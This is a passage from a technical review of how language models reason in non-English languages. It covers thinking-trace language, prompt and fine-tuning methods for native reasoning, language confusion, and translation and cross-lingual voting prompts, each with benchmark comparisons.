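Reasoning models complicate the choice because many of them write their long chain of thought, often called a thinking trace, in English by default, even when the user's message and the final answer are in another language.

Very little training can create this habit. Yong and colleagues studied s1, a family of Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 1,000 English examples of long reasoning. The original Qwen models replied in the language of the question, but English dominated after the fine-tuning. In the four languages the team examined closely, at least 92.5% of the sentences in the reasoning traces were entirely English. The same training also made the 14-billion-parameter model much better at answering questions in languages other than English, raising its average on MGSM from 70.9 to 81.0 and its Swahili score from 40.4 to 57.2.

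When the s1 traces mixed languages, it was mostly to quote a phrase from the question and then discuss it in English. One Japanese problem says that a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half as much white. The trace includes the Japanese for "half as much white fibre", followed by an explanation that "half" refers to the blue rolls and that a slightly different Japanese phrase would have changed the answer. Yong and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the model parses the Japanese rather than only translating it.

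Reasoning models differ in which language they reason in. According to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models default to English on translated competition maths, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking always reasons in the question's language. MiMo-V2-Flash reasoned in the question's language for all the Telugu problems, 84% of the Spanish and 60% of the Bengali. Reasoning in the question's language did not bring better scores. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites a study of 18 languages in which general-purpose models matched the user's language in more than 95% of their output, while reasoning models did substantially worse, mostly in the reasoning itself. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025) found that two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output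 often switched to English mid-reasoning, although their prompts contained no English.

### Forcing the thinking language with a prompt

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Reason in Your Language* that telling a model which language to think in often fails. They then tried a stronger method, starting each reasoning trace with a phrase in the chosen language equivalent to "By request, I will start thinking in [language]". This applies the principle of PRETTY's starting tokens to the reasoning.

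The tests used MGSM and two harder sets: AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. "Match" is the percentage of traces in the requested language, and all figures are averages over 11 languages, including English.

| Model and test | Match, instruction only | Accuracy, instruction only | Match, opening phrase added | Accuracy, opening phrase added |
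| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-distilled 32B, AIME | 46.3 | 25.5 | 97.9 | 17.0 |
| R1-distilled 32B, GPQA | 42.3 | 40.3 | 96.6 | 33.4 |
| R1-distilled 32B, MGSM | 94.0 | 70.2 | 98.8 | 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9 | 44.8 | 95.8 | 29.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, MGSM | 83.1 | 75.4 | 98.6 | 71.9 |

The opening phrase reduced the number of correct answers by about a third on the hard AIME problems, but by little or nothing on school maths. The plain instruction often failed to produce reasoning in the requested language. When Qi and colleagues asked the R1-distilled model to think in French about French AIME questions, it used English 97% of the time. When they asked it to think in Japanese about Japanese questions, 80% of the traces were in Chinese, as native speakers confirmed.

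These failures also inflate the measured accuracy of the plain instruction, because a model that ignores the request and thinks in English gets the benefit of English. *ExpLang* (2026) proposes either scoring only the traces that comply or counting every non-compliant trace as an error. Suppose a model thinks in Thai on 60 questions out of 100 and gets 30 of them right, then slips into English on the other 40 and gets 32 right. Its plain accuracy is 62%. Scoring only the Thai traces gives 50%, and counting the English ones as errors gives 30%. Of the three, 50% is the closest to the accuracy a user who insists on Thai would get.

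Yong and colleagues found a similar trade-off on MGSM. With English thinking, s1-32B averaged 87.4% accuracy. An instruction to think and answer only in the question's language produced 47.7% compliance and 86.0% accuracy. A translated opening phrase raised compliance to 96.2% and lowered accuracy to 85.6%. Combining all their methods gave 98.6% compliance and 84.3% accuracy. Compared with English thinking, the combination lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in the seven high-resource languages and by 7.4 points in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

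They also tried every combination of question language and thinking language on s1-14B, so the drop in score from reading a language can be separated from the drop from thinking in it. The model scored 94.4 with English for both.

| Language | English question, thinking in this language | Question in this language, thinking in English | This language for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 94.4 | 83.6 | 82.0 |
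| Bengali | 93.2 | 86.8 | 79.2 |
| Telugu | 84.0 | 60.0 | 54.4 |
| Swahili | 84.0 | 59.6 | 44.4 |

This model's score fell by about 10 points when it thought in Swahili about an English question, and by about 35 when the question was in Swahili, even if it thought in English. Flaws in the translated problems may explain some of the second loss, but the pattern is the same in all four languages. Understanding the question was the bigger obstacle for this model, which is a reason to translate the question as well as have the model think in English. *DeepSEA* gives an example of a misreading. The word *lawas* means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in the related language Cebuano, and some failed solutions to Ilocano maths problems drifted into physical health. Changing the thinking language would not obviously fix that mistake.

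Part of the remaining loss may come from how models use their own reasoning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) replaced thinking traces written in Swahili or Telugu with English translations, and models usually answered more accurately. The translation might have repaired some garbled passages, but the result suggests that models use the same reasoning better when it is in English.

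### Training a model to think in another language

A small amount of fine-tuning doesn't avoid the loss of accuracy that prompting can cause. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model on 100 or 250 maths solutions, machine-translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. They then prompted each version to reason in the language it was fine-tuned on.

| Thinking language, test | Match: before, 100 examples, 250 examples | Accuracy: before, 100 examples, 250 examples |
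| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese, AIME | 41.5, 76.4, 65.0 | 14.6, 4.9, 9.0 |
| Thai, AIME | 29.1, 99.6, 91.9 | 18.6, 4.6, 8.0 |
| Telugu, AIME | 15.8, 99.6, 100.0 | 24.3, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Thai, MGSM | 71.5, 97.6, 98.3 | 47.9, 36.7, 45.5 |
| Telugu, MGSM | 94.6, 99.6, 99.9 | 31.7, 5.5, 7.8 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred examples taught the model to write its reasoning in Thai or Telugu, but not to reason well in them. The high starting accuracy for Telugu on AIME overstates how well the model reasoned in Telugu, as described above, because 84% of those traces weren't in Telugu. On MGSM, however, the model was already reasoning in Telugu nearly all the time, so the drop in accuracy from 31.7 to 5.5 after training shows that fine-tuning made its reasoning in Telugu much worse.

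Longer training with reinforcement learning does much better. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on puzzles and maths in 11 languages. For each problem the model wrote eight solutions, a program checked the final answers, and training made the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a solution was

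R = c × (1 + ½ f + ½ ℓ)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, f rewards the right format and ℓ rewards the right thinking language. Wrong answers earned nothing, so the model could not collect points just by writing in Thai. One set of runs rewarded English thinking and the other rewarded thinking in the language of the question.

With the native reward, 94.9% of traces for the trained languages were in the right language. Thinking in English still scored higher, but only by 1.3 to 4.1 points on average, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, and reached double digits for the smallest Gemma model on easy maths in Spanish, Thai and Swahili. These averages probably understate the difficulty, because Dobler and colleagues trained native thinking only where at least 2.5% of a model's traces already used the language. Otherwise there was nothing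 to reward. This excluded most languages for several of the models.

The same study shows that the language of the training questions can matter more than the language of the reasoning. In runs that all rewarded reasoning in English, training on Swahili questions raised scores on Swahili tasks by an average of 32.2 points, compared with 17.3 for English questions. A model can apparently become much better at Swahili problems while still reasoning in English.

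Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, had the same initial problem with Japanese. After 15,000 steps of training with a reward for reasoning in Japanese, Qwen3-8B used Japanese in only 6 of 192 traces, all on tasks that explicitly called for it. A version of the model with extra pretraining on Japanese text learned to reason in Japanese within a few hundred steps, and did so in every trace, even for English questions. It was at best as accurate as the comparison models, which reasoned mainly in English, and was less accurate than them on Japanese versions of the maths and science tests. Jinnai suspects the cause was the training questions, which were mostly in English.

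Results on moral reasoning are also mixed. *MET* (2026) reports that using an opening phrase to force Qwen3-4B to think in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points on average, while a method that combined training with prompting raised both the score and the share of thinking in the user's language. Some of that improvement presumably comes from the extra training itself, so it doesn't show that thinking in the user's language has no negative effect on the score.

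### Why someone may want reasoning in their own language

A student with a maths problem may want the steps more than the answer. Someone who relies on a model's advice may want to check the reasoning behind it, which they can do only in a language they read. *MET* and Qi and colleagues both give this as their main reason for studying native thinking. Jinnai adds that developers use traces to find faults. For example, 84.8% of his own model's traces opened with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem, which anyone who reads Japanese would notice at once.

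Forcing s1-32B to think in the user's language raises its error rate from 8.8% to 9.5% in high-resource languages. If a user who can't read the trace catches no errors, one who can read it has to catch one wrong answer in 13 to make up for the lost accuracy. In low-resource languages the error rate rises from 19.2% to 26.6%, so the reader would have to catch more than a quarter of the wrong answers. That might be realistic for school maths, but few people could do it for competition problems.

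This argument assumes that people read the traces and that the traces show how the model reached its answer. Qi and colleagues tested neither assumption, and they say that studies with users are still needed. Alternatively, the model can think in English and then explain its answer in the user's language. This keeps the accuracy of thinking in English, but the explanation may leave out a faulty step or make it look correct.

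There is only weak evidence so far that thinking in a language brings out knowledge of its culture. *Building Multilingual Bridges* cites a 2025 study in which native thinking helped on culturally grounded tasks, but Yong and colleagues saw only small and inconsistent gains. Jinnai's Japanese-thinking model scored lower than the model he started from on everyday moral judgements from Japan (86.7% against 88.3%) and on a test of cultural bias (85.8% against 97.9%). It also did worse on American and British moral judgements translated into Japanese, so he attributes the lower scores to training that concentrated on maths and code.

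### Answers in the wrong language

A model can also answer in a language the user didn't ask for. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) named this failure language confusion and introduced a benchmark for it in 15 languages. Some prompts are in the language the user expects back, and others are English requests for an answer in another language. A response passes the benchmark's line-level test if every line is in the right language. A word-level test then checks the responses that passed for stray foreign words or characters.

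In 2024, Llama 3 70B Instruct passed the line-level test on 46.0% of prompts that called for an answer in the prompt's own language, and it usually failed by answering in English. Llama 3.1 passed 99.0%, about the same as GPT-4o. Prompts in English that asked for an answer in another language were harder, and GPT-4o passed 92.4% of them. Instruction tuning caused the problem in the older Llama models. Across six languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, the base version of Llama 2 70B stayed in the right language 98.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the instruction-tuned version.

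Marchisio and colleagues then compared prompting with training, using the base version of Cohere's Command R model. The figures are line-level pass rates.

| Command R base with | Same-language prompts | English requests for another language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added | 86.2 | 1.1 |
| A question-and-answer template | 85.3 | 20.9 |
| One worked example | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Five worked examples | 99.0 | 95.0 |
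| English SFT | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| English SFT and preference tuning | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual SFT and preference tuning | 98.9 | 89.4 |

Putting five examples in the prompt worked at least as well as any of the tuning and left fewer stray words in the wrong language. On English requests, 99.7% of the responses that passed the line test also passed the word test, compared with 86.9% after multilingual preference tuning. The examples weren't in the language of the answer, so they must have helped by showing what the task was. When the prompt and answer were meant to be in the same language, English-only tuning led to more answers in the wrong language, while SFT data that was just 10% multilingual nearly eliminated the problem. The benchmark checks only the language, so a fluent but useless answer passes, and these results don't show that five examples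 can replace tuning in general.

Examples can also lower the performance of a model that has already been tuned. Adding one example to the prompt raised the tuned Command R's pass rate from 68.1% to 82.9% when an English prompt requested an answer in another language, but lowered it from 98.6% to 68.3% when the answer should be in the same language as the prompt. For such a model, a separate language instruction at the start or end of the prompt is the safer first step. Command R passed about 85% of the time with the instruction there, and 69% when it was part of the request, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

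The way the software picks tokens matters as well. It can divide the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before it converts them into probabilities:

p = softmax(U h / T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities, so the model picks unlikely tokens more often. In one Chinese response, the English word "called" was only the third most likely next token, but it had a 22% chance and the model picked it. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Command R's average word-level pass rate from 97.2% to 86.5%, and its Japanese rate from 96.9% to 74.5%. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces these errors without training or a new prompt.

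Later work tries more precise fixes. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) traced language switches to a small number of units in the models' last layers and reduced confusion by editing them, with no general loss of quality. *TLPO* (2026) applies training to individual tokens instead of whole responses. It evaluates its models twice, once allowing English words and once counting each one as confusion, because technical writing in many languages naturally contains some English.

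Wrong-language answers can also distort other benchmarks. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added irrelevant Hindi text to prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, which then often answered in Hindi script. Of 148 such answers to questions the model had got right without the Hindi, 120 were still correct in meaning, but an exact-match scorer marked them all wrong. Counting them as correct lowered the measured error rate from 71% to 47%. A developer who saw only the 71% figure might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge and needed retraining, even though a third of the apparent errors were correct answers in the wrong script.

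## How do prompts that translate the question work?

When a model's main difficulty is reading the question, as it was for s1-14B in Telugu and Swahili, having it reason in English solves only part of the problem. Translation prompts address this difficulty by first putting the question into English or another language the model handles better. The simplest methods translate the question once and then solve it. Others have the model rephrase the question, or solve it in several languages and choose the answer by vote.

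### Translating first, solving second

In external translation, a separate system such as Google Translate translates the question into English, and the language model receives only the translation. This helped early models a great deal. *Cross-lingual Prompting* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier MGSM results in which a GPT-3 model averaged 29.2% when it was given the original question and reasoned in English, and 44.8% when it was given Google's translation. Its Telugu score rose from 5.6% to 42.8%. Google's PaLM, which already scored 46.8% in Telugu without translation, gained less. Its average rose from 50.1% to 54.2%.

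These gains could come from the English question itself or from the separate translator, which was trained on large amounts of translated text that the model may never have seen. To separate these causes, *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) introduced self-translation, in which the same model translates the question and then answers it. The first prompt contains four sentences with their English translations, followed by the text to translate. The second prompt gives the model its own translation as the problem to solve.

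Across five tasks, self-translation raised the average score of LLaMA 30B, a base model from 2023, from 43.1 to 46.6. Guessing would have scored about 37, because four of the tasks are multiple choice. On MGSM, the score rose from 15.5 to 16.3, a gain of two problems out of 250. A dedicated translation model gave better results than self-translation, but the difference was smaller with larger language models.

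The comparison probably favours self-translation a little. Where no prompt template existed in a language, Etxaniz and colleagues made one with Google Translate, so the model sometimes answered directly from an awkward prompt. They also warn that all the test sets are human translations, which can distort results for methods that translate.

### Restating the question

The second call in self-translation contains only the English version, so the model can't check it against the original. Cross-lingual-thought prompting (XLT) avoids this by putting everything in one prompt. *Not All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduces XLT as a six-part template. The template gives the model a role, presents the request in its original language and tells the model to retell the request in English. It then states the task, asks for a step-by-step answer and specifies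 the output format.

The instruction to retell seems to matter most. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 72.6% of the Chinese MGSM problems with the full template, 69.2% without the role, 68.0% without the step-by-step instruction, and 62.0% without the instruction to retell. The 68.0% result probably understates the value of written reasoning, because the experiment removed only one of the two requests for step-by-step work in the maths version of the template.

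XLT also depends on the model following a list of instructions. With text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, it averaged 23.9, slightly worse than asking for step-by-step reasoning (25.7). It raised Llama-2-70B-chat's score only from 34.1 to 37.3, which Huang and colleagues attribute to that model's weaker ability to follow several instructions in sequence.

Cross-lingual prompting, or CLP, splits the work into two turns of one conversation. In the first, the model works through the meaning of the question in English, and in the second it solves the problem with the original question and its own explanation still in view. The first prompt never explicitly asks for a translation, and the model often didn't write one. Qin and colleagues examined 200 first-turn responses and found a complete translation in only 24%. The model restated the problem in 51.5%, adding things it had inferred, and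 began solving it in 54%. (One response could do several of these.)

In 9% of responses, the model translated the question one clause or sentence at a time. The survey by Qin and colleagues lists this as a separate method, in which the prompt explicitly asks for step-by-step translation to keep the model from skipping a condition. In the CLP sample, these responses were right 61% of the time, compared with 39% for native chain of thought on the same problems, but there were only 18 of them.

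Combining CLP's two prompts into one turn lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The CLP paper suggests that separate turns make better use of the model's skill at dialogue. But the model often starts solving the problem in the first turn, so the second turn may also help by giving it another attempt.

### A Swahili problem worked through

Here is an invented problem in Swahili: "Juma anafanya kazi kuanzia saa mbili asubuhi hadi adhuhuri. Kila saa anatengeneza vikapu 3. Kisha anauza nusu ya vikapu vyote. Amebakiwa na vikapu vingapi?" In English, this means "Juma works from eight in the morning until noon. Every hour he makes 3 baskets. Then he sells half of all the baskets. How many does he have left?" He works 4 hours, makes 12 baskets and keeps 6.

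The likely mistake is in translating the time. Swahili speakers traditionally count the hours of the day from about six in the morning, so *saa mbili asubuhi*, literally "hour two in the morning", means 8 a.m. A model that translates it word for word would assume Juma starts work at 2 a.m. and calculate 10 hours, 30 baskets and an answer of 15.

| Method and step | What the model receives |
| --- | --- |
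| Self-translation, first call | Four example sentences with English translations, then the Swahili problem and the label "English:" |
| Self-translation, second call | "Question:", the model's English version of the problem, then "Step-by-Step Answer:" |
| CLP, first turn | "Please act as an expert in multi-lingual understanding in Swahili." Then the Swahili problem, then "Let's understand the task in English step-by-step!" |
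| CLP, second turn | An instruction to act as an expert in arithmetic in English, then "Let's resolve the task you understand above step-by-step!" |
| CLSP | Both CLP turns, repeated with German, Spanish and other languages in place of English |

Suppose the first call in self-translation produces "Juma works from two in the morning until noon". The second call will then almost certainly give 15, because the English text is consistent. With CLP, the model may make the same mistake in the first turn, but it might instead explain the Swahili clock while working through the sentence. If it does make the mistake, it might identify a ten-hour shift from 2 a.m. as strange in the second turn and return to the original.

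CLSP, or cross-lingual self-consistent prompting, comes from the same paper as CLP. It runs CLP once for each of several target languages and takes the most common answer:

final answer = the f that maximises Σₜ 1[ Fₜ = f ]

Here Fₜ is the answer reached through language t, so the sum counts the languages that gave f. Two possible sets of answers to the basket problem show when this helps:

| Target language | Scattered errors | Shared error |
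| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 6 | 15 |
| German | 6 | 15 |
| Spanish | 12 | 15 |
| French | 15 | 6 |
| Chinese | 6 | 12 |
| Result of the vote | 6 (right) | 15 (wrong) |

In the first case, the model leaves out the sale when it works in Spanish and misreads the time when it works in French, but the correct answer still wins the vote with the other three languages. In the second case, the model misreads the time in three languages, so the wrong answer wins. A shared misreading is quite likely because every path starts from the same Swahili sentence and none of the five languages counts hours the Swahili way.

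### Letting the model choose the languages

The developer chooses which languages CLSP uses, and a poor choice can lower accuracy. Qin and colleagues added languages to the vote in order of their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. Accuracy rose as they added languages with a share above about 4%, but fell when they added languages with less text.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOCAP*, handed this choice to the model. AutoCAP first asks it which languages suit the question, then asks for a weight for each. The model solves the problem in all of them, and each answer counts according to its weight:

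final answer = the f that maximises Σₜ wₜ 1[ Fₜ = f ]

Weighting the votes can let a correct minority win, but if the weights are bad, it can also defeat a correct majority. Suppose three languages give 6 for the baskets, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, while two give 15, with weights of 0.9 and 0.7. A plain vote picks 6 by three to two, but the weighted vote picks 15 by 1.6 to 1.4.

Ranaldi (2024) proposed Cross-lingual Tree-of-Thoughts (Cross-ToT), in which the model reasons along paths in several languages in parallel and moves towards a common solution over successive steps. According to the preprint, *Empowering Multi-step Reasoning across Languages via Tree-of-Thoughts* (2023), the paths share their intermediate thoughts, which is meant to reduce the number of steps. In the basket problem, a French path with the right working hours could in principle correct the others before they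 finished, but a confident but wrong English path could also introduce an error into the French one.

### Scores on school mathematics

The survey by Qin and colleagues collects these MGSM results for GPT-3.5-turbo, averaged over the ten languages other than English.

| Method | Average | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English chain of thought, no translation | 57.8 | 69.6 | 50.0 | 55.2 | 22.0 |
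| Google translation | 68.4 | 74.4 | 66.4 | 69.6 | 58.0 |
| XLT | 68.6 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 70.8 | 42.0 |
| CLP | 70.6 | 82.4 | 64.8 | 74.8 | 38.8 |
| CLP with self-consistency | 72.2 | 82.8 | 66.2 | 76.8 | 42.2 |
| CLSP | 76.7 | 84.8 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 52.0 |
| AutoCAP | 78.6 | 86.8 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 52.0 |
| Cross-ToT | 80.7 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 75.4 | 68.5 |

Google translation, XLT and CLP are hard to rank because CLP's score depends on how its first prompt is worded. Qin and colleagues tried four wordings, and the averages ranged from 66.5 to 70.6. The mean of the four is 68.6, the same as XLT's score and almost the same as Google translation's. Bengali scores varied especially widely, from 50.8 to 64.8. All four wordings beat English chain of thought without translation, so working through the question first seems to help, though CLP's small lead over Google translation may not be real.

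In Telugu, where the evidence is clearest, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 58.0% of the problems when Google translated them and 38.8% when it had to interpret the Telugu itself with CLP. The model could evidently do much of the mathematics, but its ability to read Telugu limited its score. Translating with the open model NLLB gave a similar Telugu score of 55.2, though in another paper's set-up.

The model may have understood Telugu even less well than the gap suggests, because the Google baseline seems to have had a weaker prompt. In Spanish, CLP beat Google translation by 8 points. Google's translations of simple Spanish problems are unlikely to be bad enough to explain this, and GPT-3.5-turbo solved 84.4% of the English originals with the XLT template. The prompt used after translation can make a large difference. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the same model scored only 27.1 with Google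 translation, because they gave it the translated problem without asking it to reason step by step. With that prompt, it scored only 32.0 even on the English originals.

Cross-ToT's lead over AutoCAP comes mainly from two languages. It scored 16.5 points higher in Telugu and 6.3 higher in Thai, while AutoCAP did better in six of the ten languages. Cross-ToT's Telugu score of 68.5% is also well above Google translation's, which is surprising if the model reads Telugu poorly. Comparing readings across languages may have helped, but the test conditions may also have differed. A single run through 250 problems can only give a multiple of 0.4%, which 68.5% is not, so the score may be an average over several runs or come from a different sample of problems.

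### More languages or just more attempts?

CLSP solves each problem several times, while XLT and the Google baseline solve it once. Voting over repeated attempts, known as self-consistency, can raise accuracy even when every attempt uses the same language. A fair test therefore compares CLSP with repeated attempts in English alone, as "CLP with self-consistency" does.

The vote among English solutions raised CLP's average by 1.6 points, from 70.6 to 72.2. Voting across languages raised it by another 4.5, to 76.7, so about three quarters of CLSP's gain over CLP came from varying the language. The proportions differ widely between languages. In Telugu, the English vote added 3.4 points and varying the language added another 9.8. In Swahili, the English vote added 2.0 points, but varying the language lowered the score by 0.8.

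Probability theory suggests why the English vote helped so little. If each of n attempts is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. With p = 0.7, five independent attempts give a correct majority 83.7% of the time. The English vote reached only 72.2%, so the model must have been making largely the same mistakes each time. Changing the language made its errors less alike, though still far from independent. Qin and colleagues also found more variety among the correct solutions when the language varied.

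This doesn't prove that languages contribute different knowledge, because anything that makes the errors less alike should help a vote. Rewording CLP's English prompt also changed which languages it did well in. A stronger control would combine several differently worded English prompts. *Less Languages, Less Tokens* (2026) describes a related method, Multidimensional Consistency, which combines answers to altered versions of the input. The English-only vote is a control only for CLSP, so it can't show how much of AutoCAP's or Cross-ToT's additional gain comes from better use of languages and how much from extra computation.

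CLSP's best result outside mathematics also lacks a single-language vote for comparison. On XCOPA, a two-choice test of common sense in 11 languages, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 85.3 with CLP and 92.7 with CLSP. In Quechua, CLSP raised the score from 63.6 to 85.8. A majority vote of seven independent attempts, each right 63.6% of the time, would be correct only about 78% of the time. Either the model must have answered better in some of the other target languages than in English, or the set-up differed in some other way, so this result needs replication.

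CLP raised the XCOPA scores of two smaller open models to only slightly above the 50 expected from guessing. Llama-2-13B went from 45.6 to 52.4, and Bloomz-7B from 42.7 to 51.2. These gains probably came from the models giving more answers in a usable form rather than reasoning better.

### How much of the gain survives on newer models?

The most direct replication of a voting method, in *AdaMCoT* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had discouraging results. It ran AutoCAP with six languages on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a 32-language version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. AutoCAP lowered Qwen's score in 30 of the 32 languages, and the average across all 32 fell by 5.7 points. In English, Qwen's score fell from 60.6 to 53.5. Results for Llama were mixed. Its score rose from 36.1 to 42.9 in Bengali but fell from 57.2 to 49.2 in English.

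Zheng and colleagues blame both the choice of languages and the weights. The models sometimes picked languages they reasoned badly in, and the weighted vote then amplified the errors. The models also consistently gave the most weight to the language of the prompt, which defeats the purpose of using other languages when the model performs poorly in that one.

This experiment shows that a voting method that worked for GPT-3.5-turbo on mathematics can do harm with another model and task. It doesn't show that AutoCAP's gains on school mathematics would disappear. Voting is less likely to correct a misconception than an arithmetic slip, because the misconception may be common in many languages. AutoCAP was also a baseline for the team's own method, which fine-tunes the model, and models of this size may be poor judges of their own languages.

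Translation can do little more to improve the strongest models' scores on school mathematics. Even a perfect translation only gives the model the English original, so the model's English score is roughly the most that translation alone can achieve. That limit left GPT-3.5-turbo with XLT room to rise from 68.6 to about 84, but it leaves the 2026 models in *DeepSEA* room for only a few points. Voting can exceed the limit because repeated attempts can also improve answers to English questions, but any gain beyond the limit does not come from closing a language gap. Translation could still help weaker models such as Qwen2.5-7B considerably.

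In 2023, Etxaniz and colleagues expected self-translation to help more as models grew, because its benefit increased with model size in their tests. Their largest model had 30 billion parameters and solved less than a fifth of the MGSM problems. The *DeepSEA* results suggest that the trend reverses once a model can read the original question nearly as well as the English one.

Later methods mostly change how the model reasons or how the paths are combined. *Empowering Multi-step Reasoning across Languages via Program-Aided Language Models* (Ranaldi, 2024) introduced CrossPAL, which has the model write its intermediate steps as programs in several languages. One version combines the resulting answers. *Less Languages, Less Tokens* describes Best-of-L, which replaces the vote with a reward model that ranks the candidate solutions. This could select a correct answer that only a minority of paths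 reached, as in the second basket example, but it requires a trained reward model. The paper's own method tries to reduce computation by choosing languages for each question and dropping weak paths before they finish.

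## When does translating into English help, and when does it hurt?

Translating a question into English lets a model work in the language it usually handles best, but the translation may lose something that the answer depends on. Suppose the translation keeps everything necessary in a share q of the questions. If the model gets a share e of those right in English and a share b of the damaged ones, its accuracy after translation is

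q e + (1 − q) b

Translating helps only if accuracy after translation is higher than n, the model's accuracy on the original questions. With invented values of 95% for q, 90% for e and 30% for b, accuracy after translation is 87%. A model that gets 70% of the Swahili originals right would gain 17 percentage points, while one that gets 89% of the Spanish originals right would lose 2.

### Six prompts in ten languages

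*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompts on Global-MMLU, the translated multiple-choice exam. The native prompt gave all its instructions in the question's language, including an instruction to think step by step. The translate prompt instructed the model, in English, to translate the question and options and then answer. A third prompt paired English instructions with the untranslated question and did not request a translation. Two more instructed the model to outline a strategy before solving the problem, one in the question's language and one in English. The last instructed the model to choose between the native and translate prompts.

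The table shows the percentage of correct answers in six of the ten languages, with the average for all ten.

| Prompt | Average | Chinese | Hindi | Korean | Sinhala | Swahili | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native | 75.4 | 88.2 | 84.6 | 36.7 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 45.2 |
| Translate, then answer | 84.0 | 87.5 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 64.0 |
| English instructions, original question | 83.7 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 64.4 |
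| Strategy first, native instructions | 75.4 | 85.8 | 83.2 | 77.6 | 71.0 | 65.2 | 46.4 |
| Strategy first, English instructions | 84.0 | 88.3 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 63.5 |
| Model chooses | 82.8 | 87.5 | 85.5 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 62.8 |

Translating raised the Yoruba score by 18.8 points and the Swahili score by 5.5 compared with the native prompt, but lowered the Chinese score by 0.7. This fits the formula above, since the model had little to gain in Chinese. The Korean result does not fit, because the model's native score was lower in Korean than in Yoruba, even though developers have far more Korean text.

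### The Korean score

The model probably saw more than a little Korean in training, despite what Wu and colleagues suggest. In their table, it scored 86.6 on untranslated Korean questions when the instructions were in English, so it can read Korean well. It also scored 77.6 with the other set of Korean instructions, which asked for a strategy first.

The fault therefore probably lies in the wording of the native Korean prompt or in the scoring. The English prompt requires a last line in an exact format, the word "Answer" followed by a letter, and Wu and colleagues translated it into the other languages with Google Translate. If the Korean version led the model to write its last line differently, a program searching for that format could have marked correct answers as wrong. The same problem seems to affect their results on MMLU-ProX, a harder exam with more answer options, where the native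 and translated Korean scores were 35.7 and 79.5.

Wu and colleagues do not report averages without Korean. Averaging the other nine languages gives 79.7 for the native prompt and 83.7 for translation, so the gap falls from 8.6 points to about 4. Yoruba alone accounts for more than half of the remaining gap.

The table's caption names Llama-3.3-70B, but the scores are almost certainly DeepSeek-v3.1's, presumably on a slightly different selection of questions. In the appendix, Llama averages 67.2 with native prompts and 72.0 with translation, and scores 60.5 in Korean with native prompts. DeepSeek's corresponding scores are 72.5, 81.7 and 36.1, which are closer to those in the table.

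### Does the translation help, or the English instructions?

Excluding Korean, the prompt with English instructions and an untranslated question averages 83.4, 0.2 points below the prompt that asks for a translation. So nearly all the apparent benefit of translating remains when the prompt doesn't ask for a translation. The request added 1.9 points in Sinhala and 1.4 in Swahili, but lowered the score by 0.4 in Yoruba and 1.3 in Chinese.

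DeepSeek was running in its thinking mode, so English instructions may have led it to think in English and translate difficult phrases itself. Or the native-language prompts may have been bad. A clumsy machine translation of the instructions would matter most in languages like Yoruba, and an app developer with a Yoruba-speaking colleague could avoid it. Either way, the experiment supports writing instructions in English more than it supports translating the question.

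Llama-3.3-70B gained less from translation. On Global-MMLU, translation lowered its scores in Chinese, Spanish, German and Indonesian by 1.0 to 2.8 points. On MMLU-ProX, translation lowered its scores in seven of nine languages, including Swahili, with the largest drop, 6.7 points, in German. The averages were still close, at 53.6 for native prompts and 53.9 for translation, because Korean and Yoruba rose by about 16 and 17 points. Without Korean, native prompts scored 1.6 points higher on average.

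Llama's Yoruba gain is also hard to interpret because its native score on Global-MMLU was 23.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some answers may have been in a format the scorer could not read.

### Choosing a strategy for each question

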